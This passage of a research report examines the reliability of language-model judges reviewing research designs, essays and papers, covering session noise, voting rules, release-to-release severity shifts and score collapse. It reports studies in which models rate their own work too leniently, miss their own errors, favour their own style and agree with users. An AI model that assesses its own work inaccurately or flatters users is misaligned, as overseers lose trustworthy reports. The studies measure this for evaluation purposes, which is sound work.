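All of these judges are old or small by current standards, and none of them assessed research designs. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the same 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts in three rounds of fresh sessions, looking for 150 errors that Song had planted. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its findings that were correct. The F1 scores for the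 three rounds were 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7%. That gap is surprisingly large for averages over 30 items, where most of the noise in individual reviews should cancel out. However, the records are transcriptions by another session of the model rather than raw output, and Song calls most of them unverified.

### Combining several sessions

A team can reduce the effect of chance by asking in several fresh sessions and combining the verdicts. Suppose a judge flags a certain bad item in 70% of sessions and a certain sound item in 10%, and the sessions are independent. If one flag in three sessions is enough to stop an item, the bad item gets through with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, and the sound item gets stopped with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Under a majority rule, the bad item gets through if it receives no flags or only one:

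0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 21.6%

The sound item gets stopped with probability 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.8%.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 30.0% | 10.0% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Any flag in three sessions | 2.7% | 27.1% | 2.5 | −0.7 |
| At least two flags in three | 21.6% | 2.8% | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Three flags in three | 65.7% | 0.1% | 2.7 | 1.7 |

Every rule for combining three sessions distinguishes flawed items from sound ones better than a single session does, and the choice of rule determines how strict the review is. Misses matter most for a team that treats silence as approval, so it should usually stop an item if any session flags it, then examine the objection more closely.

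A majority vote can catch fewer bad items than a single session. The judge in the example flags the bad item more often than not, but the models in SoundnessBench flagged only 26% of bad proposals on average. If each bad proposal had a 26% chance of being flagged in every session, a majority vote over three sessions would catch 17% of them. Treating one flag in three sessions as enough would catch 59%, but it would raise the false-alarm rate from 8.2% to 22.6%.

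More votes would make the majority rule worse here, because they bring the result closer to the judge's usual verdict, which is wrong. Yagubyan estimates that a majority vote needs 11 runs, on average, to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. For tasks with flip rates of 10% or more, it needs 15 runs to reach even 90%. These are estimates of how many runs make a verdict repeatable, and a repeatable verdict can still be wrong.

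The "any flag" rule also has a limit, because running more sessions helps only with bad proposals that the model sometimes flags. An average hit rate of 26% could mean that every bad proposal has a 26% chance of a flag in each session, or that the model always flags the same 26% of bad proposals and never flags the rest. In the second case, more sessions add nothing. If the chance of a flag in one session is p, the chance of at least one flag in n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays at 0 when p is 0. All the sessions use the same weights and prompt, so if these never lead the model to check whether the hedge count compares statements with beliefs, another session won't either.

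Haldar and Hockenmaier's results suggest that most errors are of this persistent kind. On the summaries, a single run of Qwen 3 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries) of 79.4%. A majority vote over three runs raised this to only 80.6%. It would have reached about 89% if every summary had been equally likely to get a wrong verdict in each run. The other two models gained just over 2 percentage points from voting.

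Haldar and Hockenmaier also warn, on weak evidence, that switching sampling off, so that the model always gives the same verdict, reduces accuracy. The three models scored 0.2 to 0.7 points below their average single run, which is within the normal variation between runs. The main drawback of switching sampling off is that the team can no longer catch a flaw missed in the first run by running the model again.

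Changing the text a judge reads can change its usual verdict, which repeating the same text can't do. When Yagubyan replaced the judging prompt with one that had the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Critiquing work in the session that produced it changes the text much more than that.

### Critique in the session that did the work

The team can ask a model whether the hedge count it just proposed is sound in the same conversation, where the proposal is in the model's earlier reply, or in a new session, where the team pastes the proposal into their own message. Several experiments have compared how models judge the same work in these two positions.

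In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors in the user's message and in the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes. When the user's message contained the answer 3, the model corrected it to 2. When Tsui started the model's reply with the same wrong answer and let the model continue, it stopped without correcting the error.

Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as the proportion by which a model's rate of reaching the right answer falls when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. A model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message, but from only 28 of the same 100 in its own reply, has a blind spot of 65% (1 − 28/80). The average was 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without special training in reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

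Tsui traces the effect to training data. Developers train ordinary assistants on example conversations that almost never show a writer making and then correcting a mistake. The examples used for reasoning models contain many such corrections, and those models had little or no blind spot. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the ordinary models' blind spot by 89.3%, so they had the knowledge to correct many of these errors.

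The blind spot matters less for self-critique than one would expect from the 64.5% figure. The models weren't asked to look for errors, so the test is closer to waiting for an unprompted objection than to asking for a critique. The errors were also planted. When Tsui took errors that models had actually made and failed to correct, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving a model's work into the user's message helps it catch some errors, but it still misses most of its own.

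Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, did ask models for a critique. The models wrote patches, which are small changes to existing programs, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the patches were to be correct. Software tests showed whether each patch was correct. In one arrangement, the model rated the patch in a new context, where it was part of the user's message. In another, the model gave the rating after its own turn containing the patch. In the third, it wrote the patch and the rating in a single reply.

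AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, was 0.99 in the new context, 0.92 after the model's own turn and 0.89 within a single reply. If the ratings of working and faulty patches are normally distributed with equal spreads, these values give a d′ of about 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7. Rating its own work in the same context therefore made the judge worse at telling working patches from faulty ones, as well as more lenient. Ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working ones, which is especially bad for a team that relies on the judge to flag faults.

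Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect. The bias appeared when the structure of the conversation implied that the model had written the patch, and it was strongest when the model had in fact written it. The bias was much weaker or absent for patches by other models or people. A team that tests its judge only on other people's flawed designs may overestimate how well the judge will criticise designs it wrote itself.

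More reasoning did not consistently help in this experiment, although Tsui's reasoning models had almost no blind spot. These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Tsui measured whether a model recovers from an error while working towards an answer, which reasoning models have practice in doing. Khullar and colleagues measured how a model rates work it has already finished, which is much closer to self-critique of a research design.

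Even so, the size of the effect may not carry over to research designs. The patches were easy to judge in a new context (AUROC 0.99). On SoundnessBench the best d′ was 1.33, so discrimination has less room to fall.

Song's experiment compared four ways of reviewing, each with Claude Opus 4.6. The table leaves out one round of same-session reviews, which Song excluded.

| What the reviewer had in its context | Planted errors found | Findings that were correct | F1 |
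|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session: the work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Fresh session: the work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session: the full history | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same session: the full history and a first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

A fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), although the language of the reviews also differed. Its advantage over a single review in the same session was small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

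The first version of the paper made a stronger claim, that fresh reviews beat all three alternatives, but this was based only on the first round, in which fresh reviews did unusually well. Song later found that 92% of the findings in one round of same-session reviews appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Without that round, fresh reviews lost most of their advantage over a single same-session review.

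Song's design may also understate the benefit of a fresh session, because the errors were added to the model's work and Khullar and colleagues found that models are most lenient towards work they produced themselves. On balance, a fresh session is worth the small extra effort, but a reviewer that finds 27% of planted errors still misses most of them. Errors of context, such as advice that wouldn't work in its intended setting, were the hardest to find, with detection rates between 9% and 18%. They are probably the closest of Song's categories to a bad construct.

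A fresh reviewer that receives only the code for counting hedges can check whether the code runs, but it can't object that hedging is a poor measure of honesty, because it hasn't been told that the count is meant to measure honesty. The team should give the reviewer the claim, the metric and the design, but leave out the model's arguments for them.

Self-correction within one session sometimes works. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried several methods of getting older models to revise their answers to questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. With Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer, average accuracy rose on all six sets of questions. With a version of Reflexion that used no outside tools, it fell on five of the six, by up to 19 points.

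The largest gain from Self-Refine was 22 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy before revision was only 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the gain may come from better formatted answers. Accuracy after revision also doesn't measure whether the model flagged an error, since a model can reach a better answer on its second attempt without saying what was wrong with the first. Tie and colleagues didn't compare these revisions with criticism in a fresh session.

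### Biases that a fresh session leaves in place

A fresh session removes the conversation, but the model may still recognise its own style. In earlier work that Khullar and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 could identify its own writing, and the researchers linked this ability to a preference for that writing. Another group attributed the preference to familiarity, because models rate predictable text more highly and a model's own text is inherently predictable to it. A third group found that models also prefer text from related models. If that holds for research plans, a newer version from the same family isn't an independent critic of an older one's proposals.

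These studies mostly concern choices between several texts, where a model can be right to prefer its own answer when that answer is better. They are weaker evidence about how a model would assess a single plan.

The user's opinion can also affect the verdict in a new session. Song cites research showing that models trained on human ratings tend to agree with people rather than challenge them. If the team writes that it has settled on the hedge count and wants a quick check, it invites approval. A neutral request that doesn't say who proposed the metric, or whether anyone likes it, avoids this problem and takes no extra work.

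Stored memory is harder to notice. Some chat products save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, which are then no longer fresh sessions in the sense used here. A note might record, for example, that the team regards hedging as a sign of honesty. The effect of such a note on verdicts needs separate testing, but caution is reasonable because, in the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, extra detail in the context was enough to change one judge's verdicts on many correct recommendations. Teams should switch memory off for critiques, or send them through a programming interface where they control the whole context.

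### Session effects in different versions

Most of these experiments show that an effect exists in a group of models, and few compare one release with the next. Song tested a single version. Tsui measured a blind spot of 52.5% in Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4, but these models differ in size as well as generation. Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias in all 10 models they tested, though not in every task, so switching versions is unlikely to remove it.

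Yagubyan's two judges come closest to a comparison of versions, since GPT-4.1-mini is the newer of two small models from the same developer. Their mean flip rates were almost equal, but they flipped on different kinds of task. The older model's flip rate was 39% on coding, 11% on reasoning and 0% on ethics, while the newer model's was 22%, 32% and 27%. These figures are rough, because each area had only two or three tasks. Still, a team can't assume that the noise floor it measured for one version, or the list of items on which that version wavered, will hold for the next. The newer model was also less repeatable at temperature zero, where 7.9% of its verdicts flipped, compared with 2.8% of the older model's.

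## How far do verdicts move from one release to the next?

A new release can change a judge's verdicts much more than a fresh session does. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a set of student essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. When an unchanged model scored the same essay repeatedly, its scores typically varied by about 43 points. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no reliable difference between successive releases of another model when they picked the better of two answers.

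The two results are compatible because Sunkavalli measured how strict the models were, while Yang and colleagues measured how often the models picked the right answer. How strict a judge is strongly affects whether it flags a research design, so a team that relies on flags has more reason to worry about the essay result.

### Five upgrades on the same essays

Sunkavalli had 12 models from four providers score 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays in Portuguese for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, with up to 200 points for each of five skills. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters scored each essay. The models scored every essay three times at a temperature of 0.7. They returned only numbers and could not write out their reasons first.

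The 12 models included five pairs of an older and a newer model. In the table below, a positive change means the newer model was more lenient. The last two columns give values for the Portuguese essays before and after the upgrade.

| Upgrade | Portuguese essays (points of 1,000) | English essays (% of score range) | Correlation with human scores | Agreement with human scores (QWK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
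| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | no data | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | +3.3 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.6 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +10.3 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −2.0 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

On the Portuguese essays, three of the newer models were stricter than their predecessors and two were more lenient. The Sonnet models' verdicts shifted in one direction and then in the other, so the direction of change in one upgrade doesn't reliably predict the direction in the next.

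Any two sets of scores differ a little by chance, so Sunkavalli used a permutation test. For each essay, the test subtracts the older version's average score from the newer version's. If the two versions were equally strict, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs at random, averages the differences for each pair of versions, and records the largest average shift among the five pairs. Repeating this many times shows how large a shift chance alone could produce. The test uses the largest shift because a big shift is more likely to appear by luck among five pairs than in a single pair.

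All five real shifts exceeded 99% of the chance values. Even the 19-point shift between the Opus versions is far too large to be luck. The differences on single essays had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair, so the average over 977 essays has a standard error of at most about 3 points. Sampling temperature doesn't explain the shifts either, because setting it to zero moved the average severity of each of the 11 judges tested by no more than 9 points.

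Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, although the evidence for this order comes from records that Sunkavalli controls.

The shifts depend on the task, though. On the English essays, Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more lenient than Sonnet 4.5. This result is less certain, because Sunkavalli ran the permutation test only on the Portuguese essays and rewording the English instructions changed which judges were strictest. Still, it is a good reason not to call a version strict in general. A team can't infer from the essay scores whether Sonnet 4.6 would flag more research designs than Sonnet 4.5.

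### Why correlation misses a shift in severity

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, scored an average of 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Sonnet 4.6, scored an average of 189 points below them. The two were 219 points apart, yet they correlated with the human scores almost equally well (0.50 and 0.53). All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56.

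The formula for the correlation explains this. If x stands for the human scores, y for the judge's scores, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

If a new version scores every essay 133 points lower, the mean score ȳ also falls by 133. Each essay's difference from the mean, y − ȳ, stays the same, and so does the correlation r. The correlation shows only whether the essays that people scored above average also scored above average with the judge. Rank correlations have the same limitation.

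A team that monitored only the correlation would have seen a slight improvement when it moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. But an essay that scored 700 with Sonnet 4.5 would typically have scored about 567 with Sonnet 4.6, which would fail if the pass mark were 600.

### Agreement with human scores moved too

Many researchers who test automatic graders instead report quadratically weighted kappa (QWK), which measures agreement beyond chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a score two categories off is penalised four times as much as a score one category off. Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which an upgrade would shift severity but change QWK by no more than 0.02.

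Contrary to the prediction, none of the five upgrades met the 0.02 standard. QWK clearly changed in four of them, which is why Sunkavalli calls version updates "loud". QWK fell by about 0.11 between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and rose by about 0.15 between the two Nova models.

That is too strong for the Opus pair, where QWK fell by only about 0.01. It also doesn't fit the Llama pair, where QWK stayed at 0.38 despite a shift of 71 points. The likely reason is that Llama 3.3 was 30 points above the human average and Llama 4 was 40 points below it, so they were about equally far off. QWK reflects how far a judge is from the human scores, but not in which direction. The other four pairs fit this explanation: agreement rose in the two where the newer model moved closer to the human average and fell in the two where it moved away.

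A team also needs human scores to calculate QWK at all, and few teams have expert verdicts on their own research designs.

### Repeating and recalibrating

Sunkavalli also divided the variation in the Portuguese scores by source:

| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Some essays are better than others on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Some topics get higher scores | 3.5% |
| Some judges are stricter overall | 16.7% |
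| Some judges are stricter on particular topics | 1.0% |
| Judges disagree about particular essays | 14.3% |
| The same judge scores the same essay differently when asked again | 7.8% |

Averaging repeated calls reduces only the last of these. It makes scores steadier, and two calls were enough for all 12 judges to meet a common standard of consistency, with nine needing only one. But, like a majority vote, the average converges on the judge's usual answer, even when that answer is wrong.

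Sonnet 4.6 shows how little repetition helps. The average of its three scores had a typical error of 243 points (the root mean square of its differences from the human scores). The square of this error is the square of the average offset plus the square of everything else:

243² ≈ 189² + 153²

If the model's scores vary between calls about as much as the other judges' scores do, unlimited calls would reduce the error only from 243 points to about 242. Removing the 189-point offset would reduce the error to about 153.

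Removing the offset requires some items with human scores. In tests that Sunkavalli added after the registration, the simplest method took the average difference between judge and human scores on a sample of essays and subtracted it from all later scores. Without calibration, the judges' errors averaged 191 points. Calibrating on 10 essays reduced this to 167, and using more helped only slightly, with 162 for 30 essays and 160 for 100. A method that also stretched or compressed the scale reached 154, which wasn't clearly better. Some of the remaining error may come from the human scores, which were taken from websites that mark practice essays and supply only one set of scores per essay.

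Calibration also has a drawback for teams that treat a pass as approval. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Calibration cut total mistakes by more than half but let many more bad essays through. A team that wants to catch bad constructs may prefer to leave a strict judge uncalibrated and check its objections by hand.

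Each version needs its own calibration. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 without recalibrating, its pupils' writing would have appeared to get 133 points worse. Calibrating each version on 100 essays removed this false decline on average, with a typical error of about 7 points in any one case. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have been enough to reveal four of the five shifts. Human standards can also move. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that people comparing answers from unchanged models became more likely over time to call both answers bad.

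### Choosing between two answers

Yang and colleagues followed two kinds of upgrade. One was an increase in size, from the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to those with 4, 14 and 32 billion. The other was a series of releases from the Chinese developer MiniMax: M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7. On three of their four datasets, the judge had to choose the better of two answers:

- LLMBar, with 419 pairs designed to mislead judges
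- PandaLM, with 894 pairs on a broad range of topics
- a sample of 1,997 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers

The fourth dataset had 200 answers that the judge graded one at a time on three levels.

Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring models on the pairs using McNemar's test, which counts only the items where one model was right and the other wrong. If the two models are equally accurate, each should be right on about half of those items. Because the team made 18 such comparisons, they also applied a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many tests.

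No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none of the nine differences was significant even before the correction. Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters made a reliable difference on LLMBar (from 46% to 62% correct) and Chatbot Arena. On PandaLM, the largest model was no better than the smallest.

Asking the same model repeatedly helped little here too. A majority vote over five samples raised the smallest Qwen3 model's score on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model mostly made the same mistakes each time.

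### How both results can hold

A change in severity cancels out when a judge compares two answers. Suppose a judge scores an answer by its quality q minus a constant b for strictness. It prefers answer A to answer B if

(q_A − b) − (q_B − b) = q_A − q_B

is positive. The constant disappears, so a stricter version makes exactly the same choices. A flag works differently, because the judge compares a single item with a threshold, and an increase in b pushes more items below it. MiniMax's later releases could therefore have become much stricter or more lenient without any effect on these tests.

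*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers. Five of them were also in Sunkavalli's study, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 was 88 points stricter than Sonnet 4 on the Portuguese essays, but on pairs the two were almost equally likely to agree with the human choice in MT-Bench (84.3% for Sonnet 4 and 85.1% for Sonnet 4.6) and to match the labels in RewardBench (94.4% and 94.2%). Sonnet 4.6 did much better than Sonnet 4 on JudgeBench (92.0% against 81.7%), which has objectively correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding.

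The choice of dataset can also hide a real change in accuracy. Norman and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, for three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. Kappa hardly changed on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457) but rose on JudgeBench (0.309, 0.487 and 0.606). The MiniMax releases might also have differed more on another set of questions.

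Two releases can give different verdicts on many pairs even when their accuracy doesn't differ significantly. Suppose two versions disagree on 63 of the 419 LLMBar pairs. If the newer one is right on 32 of these and the older one on 31, their accuracy is almost identical, although 15% of the verdicts have changed. If the newer one is right on 39 and the older one on 24, the newer one's accuracy is 3.6 points higher, but the difference still isn't significant.

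Yang and colleagues warn against concluding that new releases bring no gains. Zhang and Yang (2026) add in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* that comparing accuracy can fail to reveal that a judge has begun to give almost every item the same score.

### From essays to research papers

Criticising a research design is a different task from grading a school essay, where fluent writing deserves a good mark. A fluent proposal can still have a metric that measures the wrong thing. The closest evidence on research is Guo's *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), in which 20 recent models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR 2027 before the conference had made its decisions. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4, and Guo counted 3 and 4 as favouring acceptance.

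Claude Opus 4.6 favoured acceptance 82% of the time on the main sample of 24 papers. The share was 46% for Opus 4.7, 54% for Opus 4.8, 17% for Opus 5 and 12% for Opus 5.5. Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews of the same papers. The share for Google's models fell similarly, from 79% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In registered tests on randomly drawn papers, the share fell by 52 percentage points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, and by 53 points for Gemini.

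Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, 15 of 22 papers moved from acceptance to rejection and none moved the other way. Chance variation between sessions was much smaller. When Guo ran the same Opus version again, only one paper switched between acceptance and rejection. But of 11 comparisons between neighbouring generations, only six showed large drops, of 25 to 71 points. The other five showed changes of no more than 12 points.

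Again, the correlation between versions did not show how much their strictness differed. Guo also asked the models where each paper ranked among all submissions. On a further 57 papers, the rankings from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, but the shares of papers they favoured differed by 44 percentage points. The order of the papers also changed more between versions than between two runs of the same version, which had correlations of 0.87 and 0.94.

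The versions still disagreed when Guo gave them a clearer instruction, which said that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that they should favour roughly the top 30%. The share of submissions that Opus 5.5 favoured stayed at 12%, while Opus 4.6's share rose to 92%.

The newer version also wrote harsher critiques, which matters more than the final rating to a team waiting for objections. Guo removed the scores from the critiques and had a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rate the papers from the critiques alone. It favoured 35% to 38% of the papers based on the critiques by Opus 4.6, but only 1% based on those by Opus 5.5. After Guo had the critiques rewritten in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. According to a check by GPT-6.1 Sol, the papers' text supported 83% of the weaknesses from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those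 from Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.6 missed most of the bad proposals in SoundnessBench. Guo's results suggest that Opus 5.5 would flag more of them, but it might also flag many more sound ones. Guo had no final decisions to compare the ratings with, so could not calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. The models in Guo's study also read other people's papers with the results included, so applying the findings to a model's critique of its own plan is an extrapolation.

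### Weights or serving software?

Sunkavalli and Guo both used hosted models, and a provider may change the serving software as well as the weights when it releases a version, so their comparisons don't isolate the effect of new weights. Sunkavalli therefore limits the conclusions about essays to the services as Amazon's platform delivered them at the time.

Guo's experiment shows that the system prompt can change one version's verdicts a great deal without affecting another's. Guo ran the Claude models through Claude Code, which adds its own system prompt. Replacing that prompt with a single line cut the share of papers that Opus 4.6 favoured from 82% to 57%, but changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings. The gap between the two versions shrank but was still 43 points.

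New weights alone can change how harshly a model judges. Zhang and Yang ran open-weight models under fixed conditions on research proposals from Ho and colleagues' material. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5, although the two models were the same size and received the same prompts.

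## In what ways can a new version judge differently, and which can be repaired?

If a new version is only stricter or more lenient than the old one, a team can compensate by moving its pass mark. Moving the pass mark doesn't help if the new version ranks proposals in a different order or gives nearly all of them the same score. Zhang and Yang found signs of all three changes when they compared older and newer open-weight models as judges of research proposals.

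### Three kinds of change

Zhang and Yang describe a judge as an instrument that turns a proposal x into a score:

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is a list of the judge's assessments of the proposal on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w, which are distinct from the model's own weights, determine how much each criterion counts. The product w · z(x) is the sum of the assessments, each multiplied by its weight. The offset b raises or lowers this total equally for every proposal. The function g converts the total into the judge's reported score. A higher total always gives a higher score, but g can be steep or almost flat.

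The table applies this formula to five invented proposals. The old version gives soundness and novelty a weight of 0.5 each, has an offset of 0 and reports the total unchanged. Each of the last three columns changes one part of the formula.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | New offset | New weights | Flat g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
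| C | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Mean | | | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Suppose the pass mark is 6, so that A, B and C pass under the old version. An offset of 1 raises every score by a point, so D passes too. The order hasn't changed, and subtracting 1 from each new score restores the old verdicts.

With the new weights, the judge counts only soundness. C, an original idea with a weak design, now fails, while D, which is unoriginal but well designed, passes. The mean is still 6 and three proposals still pass, so a team that tracked only those two numbers would see no change. The team has to either rescore all its proposals with the new version or keep using the old one. The new version may well be the better judge, particularly if the team cares mostly about soundness.

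When g is almost flat, every total rounds to 7, and all five proposals pass. The mean is the same as with the new offset, but subtracting 1 gives five sixes. The team needs another judge, or a way of asking that makes this one distinguish between proposals again.

Scores depend on the prompt as well as the model version. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), replacing a five-point scale with one from 0 to 100 changed 5% to 24% of scores by more than 10 points, depending on the benchmark, even after conversion to a common scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), where two GPT-OSS models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems, rewording the prompt changed the range of the scores but left the rankings almost the same, with correlations above 0.9. A team that changes its prompt and its model at the same time therefore can't tell which one changed the scores.

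### Three upgrades on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang compared two versions from each of three model families. The Qwen models (3.5 and 3.6) both have 27 billion parameters, and the Mistral-Small models (3.1 and 3.2) both have 24 billion. Gemma 3 has 27 billion and Gemma 4 has 31 billion. They gave both versions in each pair the same prompts at the same sampling temperature, and fixed the exact weight files. They also recorded their main tests before collecting the scores for each stage.

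The judges scored 348 proposals from Ho and colleagues' material. Of these, 48 formed an anchor set, a fixed collection for comparing judges, with 12 clean proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 natural ones. The other 300 formed the pool, which Zhang and Yang sampled without regard to defects. (The main Qwen and Gemma results use 220 of the 300.)

Zhang and Yang call the proposals' known defects reviewer-verified, which seems to overstate the reviewers' role. The reviewers supplied the soundness scores, but Ho and colleagues took each proposal's list of risks from limitations that the researchers admitted in their own papers. Those lists may leave out what the reviewers objected to.

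The table gives the shifts in units of the scores' standard deviation. Separation is the difference between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, divided by the spread within each group, so it is closely related to d′.

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on the pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
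| Separation, old to new | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Pairs with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |

The two clear shifts towards leniency show that newer judges aren't always harsher, contrary to a common assumption. The Claude and Gemini models in Guo's study did become much harsher reviewers over several generations.

Qwen's change is the closest to a simple change of offset. The newer version was more lenient on proposals that reviewers had rated poorly (by 0.23 standard deviations), on middling ones (0.37) and on strong ones (0.41). It also separated clean anchors from flawed ones much better. Zhang and Yang explain that the old version scored clean proposals too low, so some of the new leniency corrects a fault. But weak proposals' scores rose too, and more of them would probably pass if the pass mark stayed the same.

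Gemma's average shift is a poor summary of how its judgements changed. The shift was 0.30 on the anchors, but the statistical evidence for it was weak and disappeared after correction for multiple tests. On the pool it was only 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. Two appendices describe Gemma's shift on proposals as lenient, which contradicts the study's main results. The average is small because large shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest.

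This is roughly what we would hope to see from a better judge. Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models. The upgrade looks like an improvement for a team that wants to catch bad constructs, although it makes old and new scores hard to compare.

### When a judge gives everything the same score

Mistral released Mistral-Small 3.2 in June 2025, and Willison (2025), in *Mistral-Small 3.2*, called it a minor update to the previous version. The description reproduced in Red Hat AI's *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506* lists improvements in following instructions, avoiding repetition and calling software tools. It says the new version "should match or slightly improve" on the old one in all other respects, so a team reading it would have had no reason to expect problems.

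On the research proposals, however, Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. Two randomly chosen proposals would therefore both have that score about 86% of the time (0.93²), which matches the share of tied pairs in the table. The average shift towards leniency means little here, because the judge barely distinguishes one proposal from another.

Zhang and Yang's software could read all 252 replies they checked, and the replies were of ordinary length. The written reasons differed from proposal to proposal, with any two sharing, on average, less than 5% of their three-word sequences. The model evidently read each proposal and wrote a specific assessment, but it almost always gave the same number.

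Zhang and Yang also asked the Mistral models to list defects without giving a score. The newer version listed an average of 8.75 defects for flawed anchors and 8.0 for clean ones, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. The older version listed slightly more defects for the clean anchors. Zhang and Yang conclude that the newer version can still tell flawed anchors from clean ones and fails only at turning its assessment into a score.

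The evidence for that conclusion is weak. With 12 proposals in each group, a difference of 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.4, so it could easily be chance. The lists would also be little use as flags, because a judge that names eight defects in a clean proposal would flag every proposal. A team would have to ask how serious each defect is.

Changing the sampling temperature made no difference to the collapse, but paraphrasing the scoring instructions helped. The share of anchors with the most common score fell from about 90% to between 50% and 73%, depending on the temperature, and separation rose to between 0.92 and 1.64. The older version had a separation of 0.73 with the original prompt and 1.17 with the paraphrase. The new version's scores still covered a narrower range than the old version's, but they distinguished clean anchors from flawed ones about as well. In this case a better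 prompt may be enough to repair the judge, although Zhang and Yang tried only one paraphrase.

Milder forms of the same problem are common. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges gave most answers high scores and often gave a good answer and a worse one the same score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5 used only about 20 different values when scoring answers from 0 to 100, and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When asked directly which of two answers was better, GPT-5 nearly always chose one, and its choices contained information missing from its scores.

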